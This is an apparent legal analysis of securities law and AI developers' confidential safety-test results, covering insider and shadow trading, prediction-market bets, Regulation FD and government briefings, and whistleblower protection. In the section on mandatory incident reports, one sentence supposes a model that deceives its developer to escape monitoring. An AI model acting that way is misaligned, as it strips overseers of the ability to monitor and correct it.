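The engineer may not also bet against her company when she reports it. Suppose she sells 1,000 borrowed shares at $120, reports the company to the SEC and buys the shares back at $90 when the story comes out. Her $30,000 profit comes from trading as an insider. The personal benefit test does not help her because it applies only to tips, and her motive for reporting is no defense to the trade. Blackmun wrote that nobody questioned that Secrist himself could not trade, and nothing in the majority's opinion contradicts him.

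An insider who tells the SEC first must still wait to trade until the information has reached the market. At the oral argument in *Dirks*, a justice asked the agency's lawyer whether going to the SEC would have been enough, and he said no. In a footnote, the Court left open whether evidence of a corporate crime is "inside information" at all, but someone who sold short in reliance on that footnote would be taking an enormous risk.

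Even after a newspaper publishes the test result, she may know something the market doesn't. For example, if SEC investigators have interviewed her twice, the existence of a serious investigation may also be material.

An outside short seller who owes nobody a duty can trade, publish and report to the SEC, as long as what he publishes is honest.

### Trading in other companies' shares

Many test results could move the shares of companies other than the developer. When someone uses one company's secrets to trade another's shares, lawyers call it shadow trading. The SEC has taken one such case to a jury.

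Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a maker of cancer drugs. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company, and within minutes he bought call options on Incyte, a drug company of similar size that was not part of the deal. When the news came out, investors apparently thought Incyte might be the next target, and its shares rose about 8%. In 2024 a federal jury in California found Panuwat liable. The judge fined him three times his profits, the most the SEC had asked for, and permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company (Baker and Erroll, 2024, *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*). The fine was about $321,000, so he had made roughly $107,000.

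The SEC had to show that Medivation's news was material to Incyte. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* quotes the trial judge's reasoning that the two companies were connected "as part of a niche section of the biopharmaceutical market". The agency also had to show that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to make this trade, and that duty has been the main issue on appeal.

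Medivation's policy forbade using its secrets to trade in the shares of "another publicly traded company", including its significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says this list is complete and doesn't cover Incyte, since the two companies made entirely different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge thought the word "including" made the list a set of examples. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes the appeal hearing of June 11, 2026. One of the three judges doubted that more evidence about the policy would have helped Panuwat. Another called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", but also asked whether a written policy should override the general duty of an employee whom a company trusts with its secrets. Akin Gump expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. No ruling appears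 to have followed. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, and federal trial courts in California will have to follow it.

Shadow trading matters most at private developers, whose staff have no listed shares of their own company to trade. An OpenAI researcher who helped find the cryptographic weaknesses could have bought Anthropic shares in November, or sold bitcoin. Anthropic was still private when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, but an employee who had seen the model's hacking results in March could have traded shares of security software companies.

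The case against that employee would be weaker than the one against Panuwat in one respect. Pfizer's purchase was good news for Incyte, whereas a leap in hacking ability could hurt a security company by letting customers find flaws themselves, or help it by frightening them into buying more protection. But a trader can also use options to bet on a large move in either direction. A prosecutor could more easily prove a case over a trade in a company whose main product the model had just defeated in a test.

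Unless the courts settle on a general duty, the limits on trading will depend largely on how each developer words its trading policy. A policy that covers only "competitors, customers and suppliers" may leave out bitcoin and most software companies.

### Officials who receive briefings

Officials learn test results too, and the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress, their staff and other federal employees may not trade on material nonpublic information they get through their work. Members and many senior officials must also report share trades above $1,000 within 45 days.

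This is hard to enforce, as cases from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Senators received a closed briefing on the new virus on January 24, 2020. On February 13, Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million, about a week before the market began to crash. The FBI seized his phone. Burr said he had relied on public news reports. The Justice Department dropped its inquiry in January 2021, and the SEC ended its own two years later. The Justice Department had already closed its inquiries into three other senators, Kelly Loeffler, James Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein, without charges.

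By February 2020 newspapers were covering the virus heavily, so a prosecutor would have struggled to show which trades were based on secret information. The Constitution also limits the use of a legislator's official acts as evidence against him. An official briefed on an AI test would find it harder to use Burr's explanation, because the public might know nothing about the result. Before the end of November, for instance, an official could not have learned about the cryptographic weaknesses from a newspaper.

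The case of David Blaszczak also made it harder to prosecute people for trading on government secrets. Blaszczak had worked for the agency that runs Medicare, and then sold information about its plans to hedge funds. An official at the agency told him about coming cuts in payments for certain treatments, and analysts at one fund used this to bet against the companies that the cuts would hurt. A jury acquitted the defendants of insider trading under Rule 10b-5 but convicted them under other fraud laws. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld those convictions and said that prosecutors do not have to prove a personal benefit under a 2002 criminal fraud statute. The Supreme Court set that decision aside and sent the case back. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled that an agency's confidential plans for regulation are not "property" or a "thing of value" under these laws, and threw out most of the convictions.

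An official may hold two kinds of secrets about an AI model, and the law may treat them differently. A developer's confidential test result belongs to the company and probably has commercial value, so it may well be property. The government's plan to restrict the model because of that result resembles the plan to cut Medicare payments, so it probably is not property. An official who trades on either would still face Rule 10b-5 and the STOCK Act. If another court revives the 2019 ruling on personal benefit, it would affect whistleblowers as well as officials, because the test that protected Secrist would no longer be a defense to every criminal charge.

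### Bets on prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A tester who knows that a model has failed its safety tests could bet there that the company will miss its release date, without trading any stock. Federal prosecutors brought their first two insider trading cases over prediction-market bets in 2026, and neither had produced a verdict by early December.

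One case concerns Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to look up Google search data, and then bet on related markets under the name AlphaRaccoon. Prosecutors say he risked about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) adds that he allegedly first bet that Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person of the year, and switched to the singer d4vd after Google's internal figures changed. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

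Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the case on September 2. His lawyers do not flatly deny that he used inside information, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that the bets were gambling and not "swaps", the financial contracts that US commodities law covers. They also argue that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

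The last argument relies on a 2025 ruling about an executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who bought items just before the company featured them on its homepage. The Second Circuit overturned his wire fraud conviction, holding that a company's confidential information is property only if it has commercial value to the company. Many test results would meet that standard more easily than a homepage schedule or a list of popular searches, since a competitor would pay to know what a new model can do. A finding that a model is slightly too flattering might not meet it.

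Commodities fraud requires a swap, but not property. Sidley thinks a swap may be harder to prove against Spagnuolo than in the other case, because the most popular searches of the year matter mainly to Google. A bet on the release of a frontier model more easily counts as a swap, because a delay can affect the developer's revenue, its competitors and its chip suppliers. If the event directly affects the finances of one listed company, the contract may count as a security-based swap, which would bring in the SEC and Rule 10b-5. Appeals courts disagree about whether sports contracts are swaps. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* reports that the Ninth Circuit's August 28, 2026 decision conflicts with an earlier one by the Third Circuit, and that Supreme Court review has become much more likely.

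The other defendant is Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier who helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Prosecutors say he turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 by betting on the raid. He has pleaded not guilty. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7 and lists charges that include unlawful use of confidential government information for personal gain. Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* raises a question like the one in Blaszczak's case, whether military plans are property. The trial is therefore relevant to any official who learns about dangerous models before the public does.

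The platforms also look for insiders. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). It searches social media and employment records for links between a bettor and the event. This would work reasonably well against a named researcher at a large laboratory, but badly against a relative she had tipped off.

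### Trading windows and prearranged plans

Employees who receive much of their pay in shares need to be able to sell them at some point. Most listed companies let them sell only during a trading window, which typically opens a day or two after the quarterly results and closes some weeks before the quarter ends. Companies also close the window early for people who know about a particular event, such as a merger.

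These trading windows follow the accounting calendar, which has little to do with safety tests, so a test can fail the day after a window opens. The developer then has to identify everyone who knows and stop them from trading. Identifying them is difficult if hundreds of employees can read the internal page with the result. Closing the window for everyone is safer, but it reveals to the whole staff that something has happened.

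An employee who trades during her company's trading window can still break the law, because the window is only the company's precaution. The SEC considers it enough that she was aware of material nonpublic information when she traded, even if she sold to pay for a house. Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* notes that trial courts within the Ninth Circuit disagree about whether the SEC must also prove that she used the information.

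Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, an employee can sell more safely by adopting a written plan while she knows nothing material that the public doesn't. The plan fixes the amounts, prices and dates of her trades, or a formula for them, and she gives up any influence over the trades. The sales can then go ahead even if she later learns about a failed test. Since 2023, most employees have had to wait at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first trade. Directors and officers have to wait at least 90 days, and up to 120 if the company's results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan come out late.

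A trading plan doesn't protect someone who adopted it while holding material nonpublic information, even if they wait before trading. In 2024 a jury convicted Terren Peizer, the chairman of the health care company Ontrak, of insider trading. He had adopted two trading plans after learning that the company was likely to lose its largest customer, and the sales saved him more than $12.5 million.

This is difficult for safety testers, because someone who sees new results every week may seldom have a day on which she knows nothing material, and a finding from January could still be secret when a 30-day wait ends. The best time to adopt a plan is probably before she joins the testing team, or just after the company releases a model and its system card. A developer could also automatically sell a fixed share of every employee's stock as it is paid out, under instructions given well in advance.

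Trading plans also have a loophole. An employee who learns of a breakthrough can cancel her planned sales and keep shares that are about to rise. She has not traded on the secret, because she has neither bought nor sold anything. But cancelling may raise doubts about whether she adopted the plan in good faith, and she could then lose the defense for earlier sales under it.

A listed company must file its insider trading policy with its annual report, or explain why it has none. Anthropic's first annual report should show whether its policy covers other companies' shares, cryptocurrencies and prediction markets. Until then, many employees may be unable to sell their Anthropic shares anyway, because the banks that run an IPO usually require existing shareholders to hold their shares for up to 180 days.

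## Regulation FD and confidential briefings to governments

The Supreme Court's ruling for Raymond Dirks led many lawyers to conclude that an executive could give a favorite analyst early news of the company's earnings, as long as the executive gained nothing personally. The SEC responded in August 2000 with Regulation FD, which requires a company that tells certain people something material to tell everyone. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the rule, does not treat such a tip as fraud. The agency received nearly 6,000 letters about the proposal, mostly from individual investors who supported it. Many of these investors were surprised that such tips were not already illegal.

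Regulation FD covers US companies with listed shares, so it now applies to Anthropic, as it has long applied to Microsoft and Alphabet. It does not apply to OpenAI while OpenAI is private, or to most foreign companies with US listings, such as Alibaba. It concerns only information about the company or its securities.

### Who speaks for the company

Regulation FD applies to disclosures by a "senior official," which means a director, an executive officer, an investor relations or public relations officer, or someone with a similar job. It also covers disclosures by any other employee or agent who regularly communicates with market professionals or shareholders.

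Most safety researchers are in neither group. The SEC gave the example of an analyst who asks a store manager how business is going. The manager's answer would not ordinarily trigger the rule, and neither would a researcher's careless answer to an investor at a party. But an executive can't avoid the rule by telling the researcher to disclose the information.

### Which recipients the rule covers

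The rule lists four kinds of recipient: brokers and dealers; investment advisers and large institutional managers; investment funds, including hedge funds; and shareholders who might foreseeably trade on what they hear.

Regulation FD's list of covered recipients does not include government officials. The first draft of the rule covered disclosures to anyone outside the company, and business groups and lawyers objected that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators. In response, the SEC limited the rule to people likely to trade or to advise others on trading, and wrote that the rule should not interfere with "communications to government agencies". A listed developer can therefore brief an agency without a confidentiality agreement, even if no law requires the briefing.

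An official may own shares in the company. The SEC said in a footnote that a company that talks to an agency in the ordinary course of business would not normally expect the official to trade on the conversation, and that an official who did so would probably be liable for misappropriation.

A company may privately share material nonpublic information with a covered recipient if an exclusion applies. One exclusion covers people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, bankers and accountants, and another covers anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The agreement can be oral, and it can come after the conversation if the recipient has not yet traded or told anyone. The agreement need not prohibit trading, though Mark Cuban's case shows why a careful company would include that prohibition.

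Regulation FD used to have a separate exclusion for credit rating firms. In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to remove it, and it no longer appears in the current text, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*. A developer should now get a promise of confidentiality before explaining a failed safety test to such a firm.

### Deadlines and penalties

The duty to publish at the same moment applies if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic. After an honest mistake, the company must publish as soon as it reasonably can once a senior official discovers the mistake. The deadline is the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange or 24 hours after the discovery, whichever is later.

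Suppose Anthropic's finance chief accidentally tells a fund manager on a Friday evening that the next model's pathogen filter keeps failing, and a colleague realizes the mistake on Saturday. By the time trading opens on Monday, the company would have to publish the material fact, roughly that the filter has failed and may delay the model, but not the prompt that defeats the filter. If publishing even that much seems dangerous, the company can instead ask the fund manager to promise confidentiality before he tells anyone or trades.

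Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. It can seek a cease-and-desist order, an injunction or a fine, and it can pursue the individual who spoke. Shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 just because a company broke Regulation FD. The SEC promised not to punish a mistake about materiality unless it was reckless, meaning that no reasonable person would have made the same judgment.

Fines under Regulation FD are small for a company of Anthropic's size. In 2016, AT&T's investor relations staff called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures to get them to lower their forecasts. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022, then the largest penalty under the rule. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every 50 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

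### Nine people who might hear a test result

| Recipient | Does Regulation FD cover them? | Main complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US testing agency | No | Other parts of the government may see the result |
| Intelligence agency | No | It may ask the company to delay publication |
| Congressional committee | Not ordinarily | Some members trade often |
| State emergency office | No | The state's pension funds may own shares |
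| Foreign AI institute | No | The STOCK Act does not bind its staff |
| Sovereign fund that owns shares | Usually yes, unless it promises confidentiality | The same government may also test the model |
| Outside evaluator | No, if the contract requires secrecy | The evaluator may also advise investors |
| Journalist | No | The article may move the share price |
| Academic shown results early | Usually not | The academic may own shares or work for a fund |

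Briefing a testing agency is the simplest case, partly because the agency often runs the test itself and knows the result first. Since it first tested Anthropic's models, the US agency has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. The White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This does not change the Regulation FD analysis, but the company has less idea who will read what it hands over.

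Confidential briefings to Congress are harder to reconcile with Regulation FD. Legislators' trades are published, so a developer can look up which members of a committee have been buying and selling its stock. The more often a member trades it, the less convincingly the company can say that another trade was unforeseeable. Regulation FD excludes disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust or confidence, but members' duty under the STOCK Act is to Congress and the public. A developer could ask the members to promise confidentiality, or brief only the committee's staff.

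The SEC excluded journalists from Regulation FD's covered recipients because it did not want to interfere with the media. A developer may therefore give one newspaper an embargoed story about a material result.

Regulation FD probably did not cover the drafts of the lattice papers that Anthropic sent to academics either, because Anthropic sent them on November 16, three days before its shares began trading. Later conversations with the same academics did fall under the rule, but they would have been lawful if the academics had agreed to secrecy or if nobody had reason to expect them to trade. The terms on which the academics received the drafts are not public.

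Other AI companies can be riskier recipients than governments. Anthropic shares safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it helped found. Google, another founding member, and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest shareholders. If Anthropic tells either of them about a failed test, it needs a confidentiality agreement unless it can be sure that the recipient will not trade.

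### Governments that own shares

Governments increasingly own shares in technology companies. The sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic before it listed. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and the Commerce Department holds the shares. If the department, which includes CAISI, also held shares in an AI developer, it would be both a shareholder in the company and a tester of its models.

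A sovereign fund may be a covered recipient even if it owns no shares in the developer. Managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must report their holdings on Form 13F, and Regulation FD covers managers that file this form. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Singapore's Temasek both file it. The rule also covers anyone who controls such a manager. Read literally, this could include the finance ministry that owns the fund, or even the whole government. The same reading would make California a covered recipient, since its largest public pension fund also files the form. The SEC is very unlikely to have intended this, given what it wrote about government agencies, but the text doesn't rule it out.

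The difficult case is an official who both oversees AI and invests for the state. Suppose a minister oversees her country's AI institute and also chairs its sovereign fund. An executive who briefs her about a dangerous model is telling both a regulator and an investor. He should get her express promise to keep the result secret, including from the fund's traders. The SEC accepted a similar arrangement for banks, under which a company may confide in the bankers who advise it without being treated as having told the analysts at the same firm.

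### Leaks and hints

Regulation FD does not apply if the engineer who read about the failing filter calls a government institute on her own, because she doesn't speak for the company and the institute is not a recipient the rule covers. Even if she told a hedge fund, the rule would not require the company to publish the result, because it does not treat a disclosure made in breach of a duty to the company as the company's act.

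Under Regulation FD, a hint from a senior official can count as disclosure by the company. In 2003 the drugmaker Schering-Plough paid $1 million, and its former chief executive $50,000, to settle an SEC case. The SEC alleged that he had conveyed bad news in private meetings with investors through a combination of words, tone, emphasis and demeanor. An AI executive could face the same accusation for grimacing when a fund manager asks about the next model's safety tests.

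There are limits to how closely the SEC can scrutinize private remarks under Regulation FD. In 2005 a New York judge dismissed its case against Siebel Systems, a software company. The SEC had based part of its argument on the verb tenses the finance chief used in private, and the judge thought that such close scrutiny would discourage companies from speaking at all.

A company can also reveal new information by repeating a public statement. SEC staff guidance allows a company to confirm a published forecast privately, but the company must consider how much time has passed and whether the confirmation adds anything material. The same logic should apply to risk ratings. If Anthropic rated a risk "low" in August and a fund manager asks in November whether that is still its view, he may learn from a simple "yes" that three more months of testing found nothing worse.

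The rumors of November 2026 began partly with what The Information described as vague social media posts by employees. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, then wrote on November 25 that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources", that AI labs had important unpublished results in cryptography. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) quotes this post and Elon Musk's reply to a rumor that a lab had broken RSA-2048: "I've heard this from a few people". Musk is a senior official because he runs SpaceX, a listed developer. But Regulation FD would apply to SpaceX only if he was passing on information about the company, and nothing suggests that he was.

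The employees' posts probably did not break the rule either, unless senior staff wrote or encouraged them. This is a weakness in the rule. The SEC aimed it at people whose job includes dealing with investors, which was sensible in 2000, but a researcher at a frontier lab may now have tens of thousands of followers, including many investors, and can move the share price with a suggestive joke.

### Essays and social media posts

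AI executives often make announcements in essays, as Dario Amodei did with Anthropic's training delay. Whether an essay counts as public disclosure depends on how likely it is to reach investors in general.

In 2000 the SEC thought that posting news on a company's own website was not enough by itself to count as public disclosure, but expected this to change. In July 2012 Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC investigated and took no action. In 2013 it said that companies may use social media if they have told investors which accounts to follow, and that an executive's personal page is unlikely to qualify without such notice. Later that year Tesla told its investors to follow Elon Musk's Twitter account.

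DraftKings, a gambling company, paid a $200,000 penalty in 2024 for violating Regulation FD. In July 2023, its public relations firm had posted on the chief executive's social media accounts that growth was strong in states where the company already operated. DraftKings had the posts removed within about half an hour but did not give everyone else the information until it published its results a week later. Deleting the posts did not help, because investors who had missed them still lacked information that others had read.

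Amodei's essays reach a wide audience, and the press reports on them within minutes, so publishing information in one is unlikely to count as selective disclosure. The risk is greater when a less famous executive reveals a material test result in a single sentence of a long essay. The company can remove most of this risk by filing the same information on Form 8-K when the essay appears.

### Briefings that developers must give or have agreed to give

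| Basis | What the government gets | When | Protection from public-records requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US testing agreements and framework (voluntary) | Access to models for testing | Before and after release | Exemption for confidential business information |
| UK AI Security Institute (voluntary) | Access to models for testing | As agreed | Exemption for information given in confidence |
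| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if deaths or serious injuries are imminent; summaries about every three months | Specific exemption for these reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Exemption for trade secrets and commercially harmful information |
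| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A safety framework, a report on each covered model, and serious incidents | Model report by release; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Confidentiality duty in the EU's AI Act |

The public knows little about what developers have agreed with the US government. On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not publish the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure how good the models are at hacking.

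In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a pledge with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that centers on internal controls and independent audits. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor who works for the company and must keep its secrets falls within Regulation FD's exclusion for people who owe the company a duty of trust.

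The mandatory reports leave out most of the worrying test results. The failing pathogen filter is not a critical safety incident under California's law, because nobody has been hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring would qualify if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Governments learn of the results left out only if the developer chooses to share them or lets the government run its own tests.

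Confidentiality is strongest where a law also punishes the leaker. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's confidential business information without authority can go to prison for up to a year. Federal agencies must normally warn a company before releasing its records, so that it can object. In the UK, information that a company gave in confidence is exempt from freedom of information requests if disclosing it would breach that confidence.

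These rules do not bind Congress in the same way. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it, and the Constitution protects what legislators say in their official work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court later held that the government could not prosecute him for it.

California exempts the developers' reports from public-records requests, but its Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must also publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year. There are so few frontier developers that investors may be able to guess which one was involved in an incident.

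### Why a lawyer might still advise against a briefing

Regulation FD permits confidential briefings, but a cautious lawyer at a listed developer could have other worries, most of which would become more serious once the company has public shareholders.

The most obvious risk of a confidential briefing is a leak. If an official tells a reporter about a failed test, the developer's shares may fall before it has worked out what the result means. The developer then has to respond quickly and accurately. An official might also trade on the information. The developer would probably not be liable for that, but it would have to answer investigators' questions.

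A briefing can also become evidence in a shareholder lawsuit, because it leaves a dated record of what the company knew. Suppose the company told the state on March 1 that a safeguard had failed, then told investors on March 15 that such a failure "could" occur. A shareholder could use both documents to argue that the company misled investors. An exemption from public-records requests does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. The briefing may also help to prove that the information was material, because companies seldom brief intelligence agencies on trivial matters.

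This worry is easy to exaggerate, because the company's internal records would usually show the same knowledge even if it never briefed the government. The company would do better to correct its statement to investors.

Briefing a government can also affect legal privilege, which normally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice out of court. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that a company that voluntarily shows such advice to the government loses this protection against everyone else. A developer can still give an agency the raw test results, but it should think carefully before including its lawyers' memo on who might sue.

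A federal law of 2002 reduces some of these risks for information about critical infrastructure, such as power grids. If a company voluntarily submits such information to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection, the department must withhold it from public-records requests, and other parties may not use the submission itself in a civil lawsuit. The law might cover a finding that a model can attack the grid, but probably not one about pathogens.

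### How bank supervisors keep secrets

Banks are the closest comparison, since they have listed shares and regularly tell the government bad news. Examiners read a bank's internal records, rate the bank from 1 to 5, and list problems it must fix. The ratings and reports belong to the supervisor, and a bank generally may not reveal them without permission. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for them. Since 2006, a bank has also been able to show its supervisor privileged documents without losing the privilege against others, a protection AI developers lack.

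This confidentiality hurts shareholders. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. Investors learned this only afterwards, from the Federal Reserve's review. A bank must still disclose the underlying facts, such as large losses on its bonds, if securities rules require it, but it can't reveal what the examiners thought of them.

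Congress could create a similar regime for AI developers. Protecting privilege would be an improvement, and shareholders would lose little that they have now. Making the findings the government's property would be a mistake, because a developer would then need permission to report in a system card that government testers had broken its safeguards. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so the public might never hear about the problem.

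### Has listing discouraged briefings?

The SEC heard a similar prediction in 2000, when securities firms warned that Regulation FD would stop companies from talking informally with outsiders. Early research by the accounting scholars Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang did not find that investors had less information afterwards, and companies published more forecasts. A later study by Gomes, Gorton and Madureira found that small companies had lost some analyst coverage. If the rule did not stop large companies from talking to analysts, whom it covers, it is unlikely to stop them from talking to government agencies, which it does not cover. The SEC appears never to have brought a Regulation FD case over a briefing to a government agency.

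Telling investors what an agency has told a company has led to SEC enforcement. In 2011 the head of investor relations at First Solar, a maker of solar panels, told analysts privately that the company would probably not get a loan guarantee from the Energy Department. He later paid $50,000 to settle with the SEC.

The best recent evidence comes from the cryptographic weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they reported promptly. The two companies behaved in much the same way, although Anthropic listed partway through the episode and OpenAI stayed private. Alphabet, which has had public shareholders for 22 years, reportedly briefed officials about its models' progress too. Anthropic may have made its first report before November 19, so the episode is better evidence of whether listing ends a conversation with the government than of whether it prevents one from starting.

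The episode also supports the lawyers' fear of leaks. Newspapers reported the private talks between the companies and the NSA within weeks, although nobody has shown that an official was the source. Secrecy also failed to keep people calm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be exposed within days.

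*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the government then coordinated their public statements of December 5. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he presumably knows what Regulation FD allows.

A developer may have better reasons than securities law to avoid briefing a government. For example, when the NSA requested a pause in cryptography research, the companies argued in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company that expects an agency to halt its work has a strong incentive to brief the agency later or in less detail, whether or not the company has shareholders.

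No developer has publicly said that it withheld a briefing because of its stock market listing, and no official has complained of this happening. This is weak evidence that listing doesn't deter briefings, because a briefing that was never given leaves no record, and Anthropic has been listed for less than a month. A better test will come when a listed developer has a bad result that only its own staff know about, and no outside cryptographers are posting hints about it.

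## When a safety concern is a protected report under securities law

If the company doesn't disclose that its pathogen filter is failing, the engineer who read about it may decide to disclose it herself. Her employer could then fire her, because most US workers have no general right to keep their jobs after revealing a secret. But two federal statutes protect people who report securities violations. Neither mentions AI or public safety, so her protection depends on what she says about investors and whom she tells.

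### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank compared

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports about six kinds of conduct: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and breaches of other federal laws against defrauding shareholders. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories, but she does not have to be right. The statute also lists the people she may tell. Its text is on the *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* page of OSHA, the Labor Department agency that receives complaints under Section 806. Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower, in the U.S. Code, is narrower because it includes only people who give information to the SEC.

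| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Employees of listed companies, of affiliates in their consolidated accounts, and of their contractors | Anyone who reports to the SEC, whether the employer is listed or private |
| To whom she must report | A supervisor, someone at work with authority to investigate misconduct, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
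| What she must reasonably believe | That the conduct is one of the listed frauds or breaks an SEC rule | That the information relates to a possible securities violation |
| Deadline | 180 days after the retaliation, or after she learns of it | Six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learns the key facts, but never more than ten |
| Remedies | Her job back, back pay with interest, special damages, legal costs | Her job back, double back pay with interest, legal costs |
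| Forum | The Labor Department; a federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days | A federal court, unless her contract requires arbitration |

The short deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley is easy to miss. An engineer fired on December 1 has until the end of May to file a complaint, and she may spend much of that time negotiating severance.

Whether a whistleblower would recover more under Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley depends on how her company pays her. Suppose she earns a salary of $400,000 and is out of work for two years. She would receive $1.6 million before interest under Dodd-Frank and $800,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. But Sarbanes-Oxley also provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which could include shares that would have vested and compensation for a damaged reputation. For staff at a frontier developer, the shares may be worth more than the salary.

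Sarbanes-Oxley voids any advance agreement to arbitrate retaliation claims. Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision has no such ban, and federal appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia have sent claims under it to arbitration.

### Contractors and part-owned companies

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended section 806 to people who work for a listed company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no employees, so a law that covered only the funds' employees would have protected nobody. Six justices ruled for Lawson and Zang. The other three warned that the same reading could cover a babysitter who works for an employee of a listed company.

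Some outside firms that test frontier models are contractors in this sense. If a tester at such a firm sees that a listed developer has misreported her results to investors, and says so, her firm cannot legally fire her for it. But section 806 protects employees, not businesses, so the firm has no claim under the statute if the developer responds by hiring a different evaluator next time.

In June 2026 the Labor Department's appeals board went further in a case brought by Gloss, who was vice president of finance at Tata Chemicals North America. This private company ran a soda ash business in which the listed company Owens-Illinois held a 25% stake. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, that stake was enough for section 806 to apply. Owens-Illinois had reported the business in the notes to its accounts under the equity method, which companies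 use for investments they significantly influence but do not control.

This reasoning might already apply to OpenAI. After OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it and accounted for the stake using the equity method, though later fundraising has probably reduced the percentage. An OpenAI engineer who reports a concern only to her manager may therefore have more protection than the company's private status suggests. But she can't count on this, because the board also relied on Owens-Illinois's seats on an operating committee and its veto over some spending, and federal judges do not have to follow the board.

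### Reporting to the SEC as well as the manager

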